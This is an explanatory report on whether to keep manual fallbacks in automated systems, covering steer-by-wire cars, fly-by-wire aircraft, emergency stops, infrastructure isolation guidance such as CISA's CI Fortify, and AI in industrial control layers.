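An experiment on programmers gives a better idea of what happens when people learn with AI from the start. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the job most like diagnosing a fault. The experiment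 covered one task and one quiz, so it doesn't show whether those engineers would catch up later.

Lenharo also reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They could relearn what they had once known, but an operator who joined after automation needs the full original training, and the plant needs somebody who can still teach it.

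## The case for removing the manual path

Keeping a manual fallback usable costs money every year. The owner has to maintain the equipment, employ enough people to operate it, and teach new staff a skill they may never need. An owner could reasonably decide to scrap the fallback and spend the money on a main control system that fails less often.

### The argument for removal

The argument has four premises:

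1. People rarely use the manual path.
2. The path adds cost, weight and upkeep. It can also break, invite mistakes or let an intruder in.
3. People often control the process worse than the automation does.
4. Duplicated electronics can be as reliable as the mechanical part they replace.

If all four are true, the fallback makes the machine more dangerous as well as more expensive. For example, sailors at the backup steering station on the USS John S. McCain turned the ship the wrong way. In Poland, attackers reached a heating plant through a wind farm's backup data link.

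A simple inequality shows what each premise contributes. Let f be the number of times a year that normal control fails and somebody needs the fallback, w the chance that the fallback then works, and H the harm it prevents. Let c be its yearly cost and m the harm it causes in an average year. The fallback is worth keeping if:

f × w × H > c + m

In this invented example, a waterworks needs its handwheels once in 50 years. They work four times out of five, and when they work they prevent 5 million dollars of damage. Each year they cost 30,000 dollars and cause 10,000 dollars of harm through mistakes.

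| Case | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost and harm |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Nobody practises, so the wheels work one time in five | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Better electronics, so control fails once in 200 years | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| The damage would be $50 million | $800,000 | $40,000 |

Rare use is therefore a weak reason to remove a fallback unless the harm it prevents is also modest. Owners may underestimate how often a fallback acts, as AECL did with the interlocks on its older radiation machines.

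The drawbacks in the second premise are real, but they depend on the kind of fallback. For example, a remote intruder can get in through a networked backup but not through a handwheel.

The third premise often rests on the wrong comparison. An autopilot may fly more smoothly than any pilot, but the pilot is needed as a fallback only after the autopilot has failed, and so only has to do better than a failed autopilot. Pilots can still do worse, as when the crew of Air France 447 turned a brief loss of airspeed readings into a stall.

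The fourth premise is the hardest to judge in general because it depends on which failures the duplicated parts share. Cars now provide a good test.

### How steer-by-wire works

In most cars, a steel column connects the steering wheel to the gear that turns the front wheels, and an electric motor adds force. If the motor fails, the steering becomes heavy but still works. Steer-by-wire has no such connection. ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (2026), an international standard, describes a system that works roughly like this:

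1. Sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel.
2. A computer calculates the matching angle for the road wheels.
3. A motor at the steering gear moves the road wheels to that angle.
4. Another motor pushes back against the driver's hands to imitate the feel of the road.

The Chinese carmaker NIO sells a saloon, the ET9, that steers this way. According to newmobility.news' *NIO ET9 first car certified with steer-by-wire in Europe* (2025), the design filters out more than 80% of road vibration and lets the driver move the steering wheel by 153 millimetres instead of the usual 60. Software can also make the steering quicker for parking and slower on a motorway. The trade publication All About Industries reports that a future self-driving car could fold the wheel away.

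Without a column, a single broken cable could leave the driver holding a wheel connected to nothing. NIO therefore duplicates the power supplies, communication links, hardware and software. The supplier ZF provides the motor unit behind the steering wheel and a redundant one at the steering gear, as Electric Cars Report's *ZF equips NIO ET9 with steer-by-wire steering system* (2025) describes. In a system of this kind, each duplicate protects against some failures and not others:

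| Duplicated part | What the second one protects against | What could still disable both |
|---|---|---|
| Angle sensor | One sensor breaks | A calibration error repeated in both |
| Computer | One computer burns out | The same bug or malicious update |
| Motor | One motor fails | A jam in the gear that both turn |
| Power supply | A dead battery or cut cable | Water or crash damage that reaches both |
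| Communication link | One cable breaks | A fault that floods both with messages |

If two sensors disagree, the computer can detect that one is wrong but needs other information to tell which. A third sensor would avoid this problem.

### A clutch or no clutch

The Infiniti Q50 of 2013 was the first mass-produced car with steer-by-wire, according to Zhou (2025), in *Chassis Three-Axis Integration*. It kept a steering column as a backup, with a clutch that normally stayed open and closed to connect the column if the electronics failed. NIO's ET9 has no backup column. *Milestone in technology partnership* (NIO, 2025) presents the removal of the mechanical connection as an advance.

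| Failure | Column with a clutch | Second electronic channel |
|---|---|---|
| One motor burns out | Works | Works |
| Both power supplies fail | Works, if the clutch closes without power | Fails |
| Both computers have the same bug | Works, if the clutch closes without their command | Fails |
| The clutch sticks open | Fails | Not affected |
| A rod to the front wheels breaks | Fails | Fails |

The clutch covers more failures, but only if it closes by itself, as a lift's brake does when the power fails. A clutch that needs a command from the failed computer would be a rerouted fallback. The clutch also adds a danger, because it could close while the steering wheel and the road wheels are at mismatched angles.

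Supporters of steer-by-wire can fairly reply that an ordinary steering column has no backup either. Regulators accept this because the column is strong. A July 2025 draft of China's steering standard, *Basic Requirements for Automotive Steering Systems* (2025), requires critical mechanical parts to be made of metal or something equally durable, and exempts them from several of its failure rules. If we count only backup parts, the ET9 is better protected than an ordinary car. But a steel column can fail in only a few ways, and it often becomes loose or noisy first. A single software error also can't break the columns in a million cars at once.

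### What China's standard requires

China published a new edition of its steering standard, GB 17675-2025, in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. All About Industries reported that a mechanical connection would be optional from that date, and Zhou also says the new edition dropped the requirement for one.

The change seems to have begun earlier, since the previous edition, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Steering system of motor vehicles* (2021), already contained failure tests for steering in which a power source provides all the force. ChinaEVHome's *China Issues Steer-by-Wire Standard with NIO Leading Implementation* says the 2021 edition lifted the ban but gave no clear framework. The ET9 went on sale before July 2026 under what All About Industries calls a special government approval. United Nations rules have allowed steer-by-wire systems since 2003, according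 to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Assessing the compliance of Steer-by-Wire systems for Individual Vehicle Approval*.

The new edition mainly adds detail about what a car must do when something fails. State Administration for Market Regulation's *Steering system of motor vehicles* (2025) includes these rules for passenger cars in which the steering motor and its control signals share a power source:

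| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The power source fails | The car slows to 10 km/h or less, or stops; it must stop if the brakes no longer meet their own standard |
| Energy left after the failure | Enough for 18 lane changes in 90 seconds at about 20 km/h, each at least 3 metres sideways |
| The backup battery is too old to provide this | A yellow warning and a message that it needs checking |
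| The battery cannot power half of the lane changes | A red warning |

The lane-change test is an alternative to a much longer test, which the 2021 edition also contained. In the longer test, the car must drive 24 figures of eight at 10 km/h with a 20-metre turning radius. If each figure is two full circles, the car covers about 6 kilometres and needs power for some 36 minutes. The Chinese industry ministry's *Drafting Notes on the Steering Standard* (2025) explain that this demanded too much of the battery in electric cars that use the same energy source for steering and driving.

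Ninety seconds may be enough because the car has to steer only until it has slowed down. Under the version of the rules in the drafting notes, a car that detects a fault normally gives the driver 60 seconds to respond before it slows by itself. It then normally brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared. At 120 km/h, a car whose driver does nothing would travel 2 kilometres in the first minute, then take about 15 seconds and 280 metres to slow to 10 km/h. The steering therefore has to keep working for about 75 seconds after the fault is detected, by which time the car is close to a safe stop.

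The drafting notes also describe tests in which engineers cause a fault at 80 km/h and the car must stay within a lane 3.5 metres wide. Three trial cars completed the figures of eight after a simulated power failure. These tests are demanding, but they mostly concern the failure of one part. Under the July 2025 draft, testers must assume a single fault at a time unless a rule specifies otherwise, and the stated aim in the drafting notes is to keep the car drivable after a single failure. A test that switches off one computer could miss a bug shared by both. Manufacturers must also submit a safety analysis, which would have to identify such a bug.

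NIO helped draft the standard. Carmakers often do this because they know the technology best, but their involvement makes it more important that the testing laboratories are independent.

### What the ISO standard adds

The ISO standard, published in May 2026, requires a car to keep steering after an electrical fault, including one in the power supply or communications that the steering relies on. The system must isolate the faulty part and keep the steering working until the car has slowed to 10 km/h or less and warned the driver, which the standard defines as a safe state.

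ISO also lets the car's path depend on systems other than steering, such as the brakes and the drivetrain. Braking the wheels on one side pulls a car towards that side, so a carmaker could use the brakes as a rough second way to steer. This would add diversity that a second copy of the steering computer does not, as long as the brakes don't need the same computer or battery. China's drafting group was stricter about a similar idea, and concluded that if a car's only backup is rear-wheel steering, its main steering must still pass the tests.

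ISO calls its steer-by-wire requirements "necessary but not sufficient". They apply only when a driver is holding the wheel, although automated driving is one of the main reasons to remove the steering column. ISO also acknowledges that nobody yet has experience with widespread use of steer-by-wire in mass-market cars.

### 4.5 failures in a billion hours

NIO puts the probability of losing steering in the ET9 at 4.5 FIT, or failures in time, which means 4.5 failures per billion hours of operation. newmobility.news converts this to one failure in 25,368 years. That is correct for a car that runs day and night, but a fleet of ordinary cars gives a better idea of the risk. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year:

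1,000,000 × 400 × 4.5 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1.8 losses of steering a year

| Cars on the road | Expected losses of steering a year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.018 |
| 1 million | 1.8 |
| 100 million | 180 |

The risk to one driver is tiny, because over 15 years the car would have about a 1 in 37,000 chance of losing its steering, and some of those failures would happen at low speed, such as in a car park. NIO also says the system is 2.2 times safer than ordinary electric power steering. That would put ordinary steering at about 10 failures per billion hours, but the comparison is meaningful only if both figures count the same event. If the steering motor fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still steer through the column.

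NIO can't have measured 4.5 FIT on the road before selling the car. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, it would need about 670 million hours of driving without a loss of steering. A fleet of 100,000 cars would take nearly 17 years to drive that many hours. The figure was presumably calculated from the failure rates of parts, as such figures usually are. newmobility.news and Zhou both repeat it without explaining the method.

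This kind of calculation handles burnt-out chips and broken wires well. It may leave out bugs, faulty updates and attacks, because these have no steady rate per hour. In the beta-factor model, shared causes like these can account for most of the risk once each channel is reliable. It would help to know whether NIO's two sets of software are copies or were written separately, though Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs can share mistakes.

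Suppose a faulty update reaches a million cars and one in 10,000 loses its steering before the company withdraws it. That is 100 losses within days, as many as we would expect in 55 years from NIO's figure. An attacker who could send updates might do far worse. A steel column cannot fail because of a software update, whether faulty or malicious.

### Fly-by-wire aircraft

Aircraft designers faced the same choice decades earlier, and for some aircraft a manual path was useless. The F-16 fighter, which first flew in 1974, is deliberately unstable at lower speeds to make it more agile. If a gust tips the nose of a stable aircraft, the nose tends to return by itself, but in an unstable aircraft it keeps moving away, faster and faster.

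Suppose the error doubles every quarter of a second. A tilt of 1 degree becomes 4 degrees after half a second, about when a pilot might begin to react, and 16 degrees after a full second. The pilot would always be correcting an error that had already grown. A computer can respond within hundredths of a second. Cables from the stick to the tail would let the pilot move the controls but not fly the aircraft, so the F-16 has no mechanical backup. It has four parallel electronic channels instead, and the pilot can eject if they all fail.

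Airbus removed the manual path from its airliners cautiously. The A320, which entered service in 1988, uses computers for normal flight but kept mechanical links to the rudder and the stabilizer trim, so that pilots could keep the aircraft roughly under control while they tried to restart the computers. On the much larger A380, Airbus replaced the mechanical backup with a separate electrical one, which has its own control unit and power source. The A380's main computers are also of two types, with different hardware and software.

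Airbus therefore removed the cables without relying on more copies of the same computer. The A380 suggests that an electronic fallback can be a good one if its designers separate it from the main system as carefully as they would a mechanical one. Carmakers can use the same method, but they face harder conditions in some ways. Huanqiu's *From "Innovation" to "Setting the Standard"* points out that a car has to last more than 15 years on open roads, with drivers of very different abilities.

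### Why China still requires mechanical door releases

China lets carmakers omit the steering column, but from 2027 it will require a mechanical release on car doors. The two rules are compatible because people need steering and doors at different times.

| | Steering | Door release |
|---|---|---|
| Why somebody needs the backup | A fault in the steering's electronics or power | Often a crash that has cut the power |
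| How long the backup must last | Until the car has slowed, about 75 seconds in the example above | Until everyone is out, perhaps many minutes after the crash |
| What happens once the car stops | Nobody needs to steer | People may still need to escape |
| Mechanical alternative | A column from the steering wheel to the steering gear | A short cable inside the door |

A second battery can be a good backup for steering, because a fault that disables the first battery will usually leave the second one intact. It is a poor substitute for a door cable, because one crash can destroy both batteries and trap the passengers. The cable is also cheap and small, so removing it saves much less than removing a steering column.

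### When removal is defensible

The waterworks inequality suggests three conditions for removing the manual path. If people cannot control the process by hand, or would make things worse by trying, w is close to zero and the manual path has little value. If they can, whatever replaces the manual path has to cover the same failures, so it must be diverse as well as redundant. No replacement covers every failure, so the machine should also be able to reach a safe stop before the replacement fails or runs out of power.

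| Machine | Hand control impossible or worse? | Replacement diverse? | Safe stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Yes | Only partly, with four similar channels | For the pilot, by ejecting |
| Airbus A380 | Partly; muscle alone cannot move its large control surfaces | Yes | Yes, if the backup lasts until landing |
| NIO ET9 | No, drivers can steer through a column | Unclear | Yes, if the steering lasts about 75 seconds |
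| Electricity substation | No, crews in Ukraine closed breakers by hand | Often not | No, because cutting the power is the harm |

Removing the manual path is easiest to defend when all three conditions hold, but meeting one condition well can partly make up for meeting another poorly. The substation meets none of them, so a utility that removes its manual switches would need an exceptionally good replacement.

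The case for removing the steering column is less clear in the ET9, because its drivers could have used one. NIO removed it for space, comfort and future automation. The result may still be safer than ordinary steering if NIO's figure is roughly right and no shared fault appears. The case is stronger for a self-driving taxi with nobody in the driver's seat to use a column. The taxi would still need a way to stop if both steering computers failed, such as brakes with their own computer and power supply.

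## Engineering, drills and rules that keep a path outside the software

### The hardwired emergency stop

The red button on a factory machine is the most familiar way to stop equipment without its computer. A hardwired button does this by cutting the power. On a conveyor belt with an electric motor, it works like this:

1. A small current runs through the button's closed contacts and then through the coil of a contactor, a heavy relay that connects the motor to its supply.
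2. The coil acts as a magnet and holds the contactor closed against a spring.
3. When somebody hits the button, its stem forces the contacts apart, even if they have stuck together.
4. The current stops, the spring opens the contactor, and the motor loses power, whatever the computer is telling it to do.

A cut wire also stops the belt, so the circuit is fail-safe. Its weak point is the contactor, whose contacts can weld shut. Designers therefore often put two contactors in series and block a restart unless both have opened.

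Some machines stop faster if the power stays on to brake them. A heavy saw blade may spin for a minute without power, but its motor could stop it in two seconds. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Yes |
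| 1 | The motor brakes the machine, then power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The motor brakes the machine and power stays on | No |

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function. The button must stay in until someone releases it by hand, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The standard also forbids manufacturers from using an emergency stop in place of guards and interlocks.

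The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1 required hardwired electromechanical parts for a category 0 emergency stop, which ruled out software and data networks. The 2005 edition dropped this restriction. By then, manufacturers could buy safety controllers that check themselves for faults, and hardwiring dozens of buttons along a production line took a lot of wire. On many newer machines, the button sends repeated messages to a safety controller, which stops the machine if the messages stop, so cutting the cable also stops the machine. But an intruder who can rewrite the safety controller's program, as the Triton attackers did, may be able to disable the button.

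### Danzig's case for analog safeguards

When staff at a waterworks or power company can't trust the computers, they need a way to keep the service running and monitor the process, so an emergency stop is of little use to them.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed giving up some of the benefits of digital systems for this purpose. In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), he argued that the features that make these systems useful also make them insecure. Intruders can use the same connections that let colleagues work together, and software that is flexible enough to improve easily is also easy to subvert. Ordinary security measures help but cannot fully protect these systems. According to Just Security's summary, *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, Danzig recommended stripping key systems down to fewer functions, adding people and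 non-digital parts, and using backups of different kinds.

Danzig suggested in an interview with Walsh (2015, *Danzig*) that a power company could run its operations digitally but keep at least some of its safety system analog. An attacker then "can't control both your system and your ability to perceive your system", both of which Stuxnet controlled at Natanz.

A person can also serve as the non-digital part. Danzig gave the example of a program that issues new passwords automatically until requests reach ten times the usual number, at which point a person has to approve them. This safeguard works only if an attacker cannot alter the count. If the same program counts the requests and issues the passwords, an intruder who controls it can make the count look normal.

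Danzig wanted analog parts to make attacks harder and more visible. He did not expect them to keep intruders out or protect secrets, and thought a committed attacker with enough resources could get around them. In a talk with the same title as the report, Danzig (2015) suggested that the US government build one or two model systems, such as a less vulnerable Navy ship or a power system, and draw general design principles from them. Building them would have helped to settle how much protection analog parts provide, which the argument alone cannot do.

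### Working backwards from the worst outcome

A plant may have thousands of digital parts, too many for its owner to give each one a manual backup. Idaho National Laboratory developed a method for choosing which to back up, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells companies to suppose that this attacker already has every password, understands the process and can afford the necessary equipment.

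The method has four phases. The waterworks in the right-hand column is invented.

| Phase | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consequence prioritization | Which outcome could we not withstand? | Customers receive water with far too much chlorine |
| 2. System-of-systems analysis | What does that outcome depend on? | The chlorine pump obeys a PLC, which accepts any command from the control server |
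| 3. Consequence-based targeting | What would an attacker need to know and reach? | The pump model, the PLC's program and the alarm settings |
| 4. Mitigations and protections | What physical change would prevent it? | A pump too small to deliver a harmful dose |

Suppose the normal dose is 2 milligrams per litre and the existing pump could deliver 20. If the owner installs a pump that can deliver only 3 at the plant's normal flow, an attacker with every password can raise the dose only to 3. The limit also applies to the operators, who might need 5 milligrams after a flood contaminates the river. The owner could keep a larger pump in a store room for such emergencies, and somebody would have to connect it by hand.

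To choose the worst outcomes, a company sets a threshold, such as an outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. Its staff then list events that could cross the threshold, including past accidents and natural disasters, because an attacker might reproduce their effects. They drop any event that nobody could cause through a computer and score the rest at 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as the area affected, the length of the outage, the danger to people and whether the company could trust its system again afterwards.

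Another criterion is how widely the power company has installed the vulnerable equipment. Using one model of controller in every substation simplifies technicians' work. But Freeman and colleagues warn that if malware disables that model everywhere, the company may not have enough people to repair or replace the controllers. This is the same staffing problem as sending 15 crews to 120 substations at once.

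The method gives much more weight to the size of the harm than to the likelihood that someone will attempt the attack. That is sensible when there is no good way to estimate the probability, but the company can't use the scores to judge whether an expensive barrier is worth the money. The small pump is easy to justify because it costs little. When no physical change is practical, the company uses its phase 3 list to watch for anyone gathering the information an attacker would need.

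### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid led some US politicians to take an interest in older controls. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) noted that the attack could have been worse, and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. A group of senators including Angus King first introduced a bill in June 2016, and it became law in December 2019 as section 5726 of a defence act.

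The House version, as published by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, directed the national laboratories to evaluate "analog and nondigital control systems" among other ways to protect the most critical equipment. Electrical Contractor reported that the list also included physical controls, and that the energy secretary would tell Congress whether the techniques were feasible.

The bill ordered a study of such controls but did not require any utility to install them. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources described a two-year pilot programme, voluntary for companies, with $10 million authorised for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. The bill gave no agency new power to regulate.

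The U.S. Department of Energy set up a task force in which 35 organisations took part. According to the department's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022), by June 2022 the task force had described 20 new categories of vulnerability, drawn up model designs for control networks and built a searchable guide to more than 75 standards. It had also written a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which encourages engineers to design out the worst effects of an attack.

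The department's announcement does not mention a trial of analog controls, but one may have taken place, because the announcement does not list everything the task force produced. The published results do not show whether a modern utility would be safer with some of its old controls back, which was the question that had made the bill unusual.

### CI Fortify

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, returned to the subject of manual operation in CI Fortify, a programme it launched on 5 May 2026 and modelled on Australian advice from 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that intelligence agencies fear China might sabotage Western infrastructure to keep other countries out of a war over Taiwan, and that the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon seemed to be preparing for this.

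CISA asks operators to plan for a conflict in which telephone and internet connections, equipment makers, service companies and suppliers are unreliable, and attackers already have some access to the OT network. Such a plan cannot rely on keeping intruders out or on getting help from the manufacturer.

The programme calls for two abilities, isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting vital systems from other networks while continuing to serve the most important customers. Recovery means replacing damaged systems or switching to manual control if isolation fails. An operator needs both because disconnecting a network stops an intruder from sending new commands but does not remove malware already inside, so malware set to open breakers at midnight would still open them.

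Prioritizing important customers is harder for water utilities than for electricity companies. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out that an electricity company can choose to supply one customer over another, but water systems are not designed to do that. A waterworks may have to maintain pressure across a whole district to supply one hospital.

### Separation and isolation

On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced detailed guidance on isolation, written with Australian and other partners. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) distinguishes isolation from physical separation. A control network is physically separate if it shares no active equipment, such as switches, routers or computers, with other networks. It can be isolated if staff can disconnect it from those networks without stopping the service.

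A plant with its own network switches and cables can still fail when somebody disconnects it from the office network, because its computers rely on services that run there. The guidance lists many of these services, and Crowell, a law firm, adds the servers that check software licences.

| Shared service | What could happen after disconnection |
|---|---|
| Identity | Operators cannot log in |
| Name and address lookup | Computers cannot find each other |
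| Time | Clocks drift, so records no longer match and some security checks fail |
| Storage and backup | Staff cannot get the saved programs they need for repairs |
| Shared host computers | Operators' screens go blank, if the software behind them runs in the office data centre |
| Security certificates | Devices refuse to connect once their certificates expire |
| Licence servers | Software refuses to start |

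Owners have to move such services, along with backup power and cooling, into the control network before a crisis. A backup generator is a poor safeguard if an intruder in the office network can switch it off.

Full isolation may be impossible for a company with hundreds of scattered sites, because it has to rent lines from a telephone company. The guidance advises such companies to treat those lines as hostile and use separate devices to encrypt everything sent over them. Encryption prevents an attacker from reading or forging commands, but the company still needs people who can reach the sites when a line fails.

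### Disconnecting in five steps

An operator does not have to disconnect everything at the first sign of trouble. The guidance gives an example for a fictional electricity transmission company, which cuts its connections in this order:

1. Stop staff who work from home from reaching the control network.
2. Stop remote access from the company's own buildings.
3. Cut all links between the control network and other networks.
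4. Cut the less important links to other control networks.
5. Isolate the control network and vital systems completely.

The early steps mostly inconvenience people, who have to travel to a control room to work. Later steps interrupt the data that computers exchange automatically, including with neighbouring utilities and the organisations that schedule power. People then have to pass on the data themselves, for instance by reading figures over the phone. If the phones are also down, as CISA asks operators to assume, the company needs a radio or a schedule agreed in advance that it can follow without talking to anyone.

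The guidance tells companies to decide in advance what will trigger each step. This matters because disconnecting has immediate downsides, while the attack may never come. A manager without an agreed trigger will be tempted to wait for more evidence, and the intruder can use that time.

### Why a partial test can mislead

The guidance recommends that operators regularly test isolating all vital systems at the same time, because testing only some may miss dependencies. Suppose a control room and a pumping station both check logins with the office, and each can send its requests through the other if its own link fails. A test that cuts only one link would miss that both sites depend on the office.

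| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the control room from the office | Logins work, through the pumping station |
| Disconnect the pumping station from the office | Logins work, through the control room |
| Disconnect both | Nobody can log in |

Both partial tests succeed, so the manager could truthfully report that every site had passed. But in a real crisis, the company would disconnect both sites and lock out its own operators.

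The length of a test matters too, because the company might have to remain isolated for months. Computers often store recent logins for days, and a certificate may not expire for weeks, so an afternoon's test would miss the failures that begin when either expires. Staff can find some of these failures sooner by clearing the stored logins and moving the clocks forward on a test copy of the system.

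A full test could interrupt the service by exposing an undiscovered dependency. A company can reduce that risk by testing when demand is low, with extra crews on site and somebody ready to reconnect the cables. It is much better to find the dependency in a test than during an attack, when reconnecting would let the intruder back in.

### Drills and one real attack

Discussion exercises are cheaper and put no customers at risk. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (Culler, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called "Day Without Automation". Participants map what depends on digital control, imagine losing all of it for 24 hours, work out what would fail, and plan safeguards. The exercise can reveal a missing procedure or a shortage of staff. It is less likely to reveal the login problem above, because participants can discuss only dependencies that at least one of them suspects.

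A water company in Pennsylvania talked through an imagined attack in which its pumps and chemical feeds failed. The Pennsylvania National Guard reports that the company's production director decided to shut down the plant, take it off SCADA and run it by hand. The attack fell on a public holiday, so managers had to call in several more people. Staff would first restart the pumps that send stored water to customers, then bring back the treatment process. The stored water would give them time to do this, but nobody ran the plant by hand, so the exercise could not show whether the water would last long enough.

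The American exercise Crit-Ex 16.2 was more realistic. Attackers broke into the controls of a working water treatment plant at a military training centre, and participants watched the resulting leaks and spills on cameras. This at least tested how people react to physical damage, though no town depended on the plant.

The clearest success came during a real attack, when ransomware hit a sewer utility in 2021. WaterISAC's *Water Sector Cybersecurity Incident Case Study #003* reports that staff switched to manual operation without a problem and made more frequent rounds of the equipment. It is encouraging that an ordinary utility could do this, but it is only one case, and a utility that struggled might be less willing to publish its experience. None of these accounts measures how long a crew can keep working by hand, which is what an operator preparing for months of isolation most needs to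 know.

### Cost, patches, parts and people

A critic of CI Fortify quoted by ComplexDiscovery expects that many companies are "not going to spend the money" to be able to disconnect smoothly. CISA answers that the same preparations help with natural disasters, communications outages and equipment failures, according to The National CIO Review's *CISA Launches CI Fortify to Strengthen National Infrastructure Security*.

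This can change the calculation a lot. In the earlier example, handwheels that the waterworks needed once in 50 years brought a benefit of 80,000 dollars a year. If storms and telephone failures mean it needs them once in 20 years, the benefit rises to 200,000 dollars. But much of that benefit goes to customers who avoid a water shortage, while the company pays the whole cost. Isolation could therefore be a bad investment for the company's shareholders even when it is a good one for the town.

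The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that isolated computers also miss security updates, and warns that staff will carry data in on memory sticks, which can bring in malware. The computers that scan those sticks may be out of date too. A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, is a partial remedy. It can send readings out of the plant without letting commands in, but a badly installed one can disrupt the plant's own communications. A company that isolates its network only in a crisis misses fewer updates, since it can install them until then and again before it reconnects.

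Spare parts and outside help will be scarce if many companies need them at once. The guidance predicts that operators will compete for technicians, fuel and chemicals, and advises them to check that their contracts give them priority. This cannot work for every company, because a manufacturer with ten engineers cannot put fifty customers first. A spare controller in stock is more dependable than contractual priority, provided staff have practised installing it.

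Staff are harder to keep in reserve, but good instructions let a company use more of the people it has. FlaWARN's *Back to Basics* (2022), guidance for Florida water utilities, recommends a procedure for moving the entire system from SCADA to manual control, and simpler procedures for each important process. FlaWARN advises the chief operator to write them with photographs and labels, so that a new employee alone on a shift can follow them, and to keep copies in several places. It also advises utilities to test their operators on the procedures regularly. As Bainbridge warned, though, no set of instructions covers every fault.

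### Voluntary guidance

CI Fortify is advisory, although the July guidance often uses the word "must". WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) says the programme "encourages" operators to prepare. CISA has begun a few trial assessments of companies' ability to operate in isolation. It relies heavily on its regional offices for this work, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that layoffs, retirements and forced relocations have hit those offices hard. CISA has permission to hire 329 people for critical vacancies across the agency.

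Danzig had recommended going further for private systems that national security depends on, by combining persuasion, government purchasing rules, subsidies and regulation. He wanted regulators to specify the result and leave the method to companies, because technology changes faster than rules. Such a rule might require a waterworks to supply a hospital for 30 days without outside networks, and let it choose among handwheels, local controllers and extra staff.

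American states can already set conditions when they fund energy projects. Culler and colleagues offer them a scoring sheet with 12 principles, each worth one to three points. Under "planned resilience", a project gets one point if it has no plan for manual operation, two if it has an untested manual mode, and three if it has tested manual operation.

The effect depends on the sheet's share of a proposal's total score, which is 5% in one of the guide's examples. If all 12 principles have equal weight, an applicant who drops from three points to one on planned resilience loses less than 0.3% of the total and could make that up with a slightly cheaper bid. The guide also lets states make cyber-informed engineering mandatory. A state could then refuse to pay for a hospital's backup power system until its operators had run it by hand.

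## What AI in the control layer changes

A PLC follows instructions that an engineer wrote, such as "open the valve when the tank is less than half full". Many AI systems instead learn what to do from data, and companies have begun to add them to ordinary controllers or use them as replacements. What a fallback has to cover depends on the job the AI does. At the water tank, it could do any of four:

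| Role | What the AI does | What the operator can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends a water level | Choose a level herself |
| Sets targets | Sends a set point to the PLC | Enter a set point at the PLC |
| Commands | Opens and closes the valve | Switch to another controller or turn the handwheel |
| Watches | Looks for faults or intruders | Rely on gauges and ordinary alarms |

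An AI adviser that stops working does little harm if the operator still knows how to choose a level. The AI in the Polish colonoscopy study was an adviser, and the doctor was the fallback. Wrong advice is more dangerous than no advice because the operator has to notice the error.

If an AI that sets targets goes offline, the PLC can hold the last set point, but a set point that works at noon may be too low by evening. Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of AI that commands equipment directly. Their usual fallback is to stop and request help from a person.

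Industrial examples are harder to check. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that AI is moving from supporting roles into direct control of grids, factories and data centres. Some companies are also exploring AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for mines and for battery, solar and wind farms. Robert Lee runs the security company Dragos and is well placed to know, but he names no operators, so outsiders cannot tell which fallbacks these sites have kept.

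### An agent that can restart a live process

A plant could let an AI that watches for intruders also respond when it finds one. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to do this on a software replica of a small plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks, but no real plant has run it.

Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of data packets, such as the number travelling between a PLC and the supervisory computers. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset restarts the machine and changes its password and network address. This shuts out an intruder but can briefly interrupt the process.

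The agent cannot see the intruder directly. Its best version keeps 500 guesses about how far an intruder has got and updates them with each new set of counts. It learned when to act by reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, in which it tried to keep its total cost low:

| Situation or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Intruder has broken into a computer | 1.5 per interval |
| Intruder has learned to control the tanks from that computer | 3.5 per interval |
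| Intruder has corrupted a tank's process | 10 per interval |
| Agent resets a computer | 2 |
| Agent resets a tank's process | 3 |

These numbers determine how readily the agent interrupts the plant. Suppose it considered only one interval at a time, and let p be the probability that an intruder has corrupted a tank's process. The agent would reset the process when 10p > 3, that is, when p exceeded 30%. If its estimates were accurate, seven in ten resets made right at that threshold would be unnecessary. That may be acceptable for a water tank. In a plant where every interruption ruins a batch of chemicals, the owner might set the penalty for a reset at 9, and the agent would reset only when p exceeded 90%.

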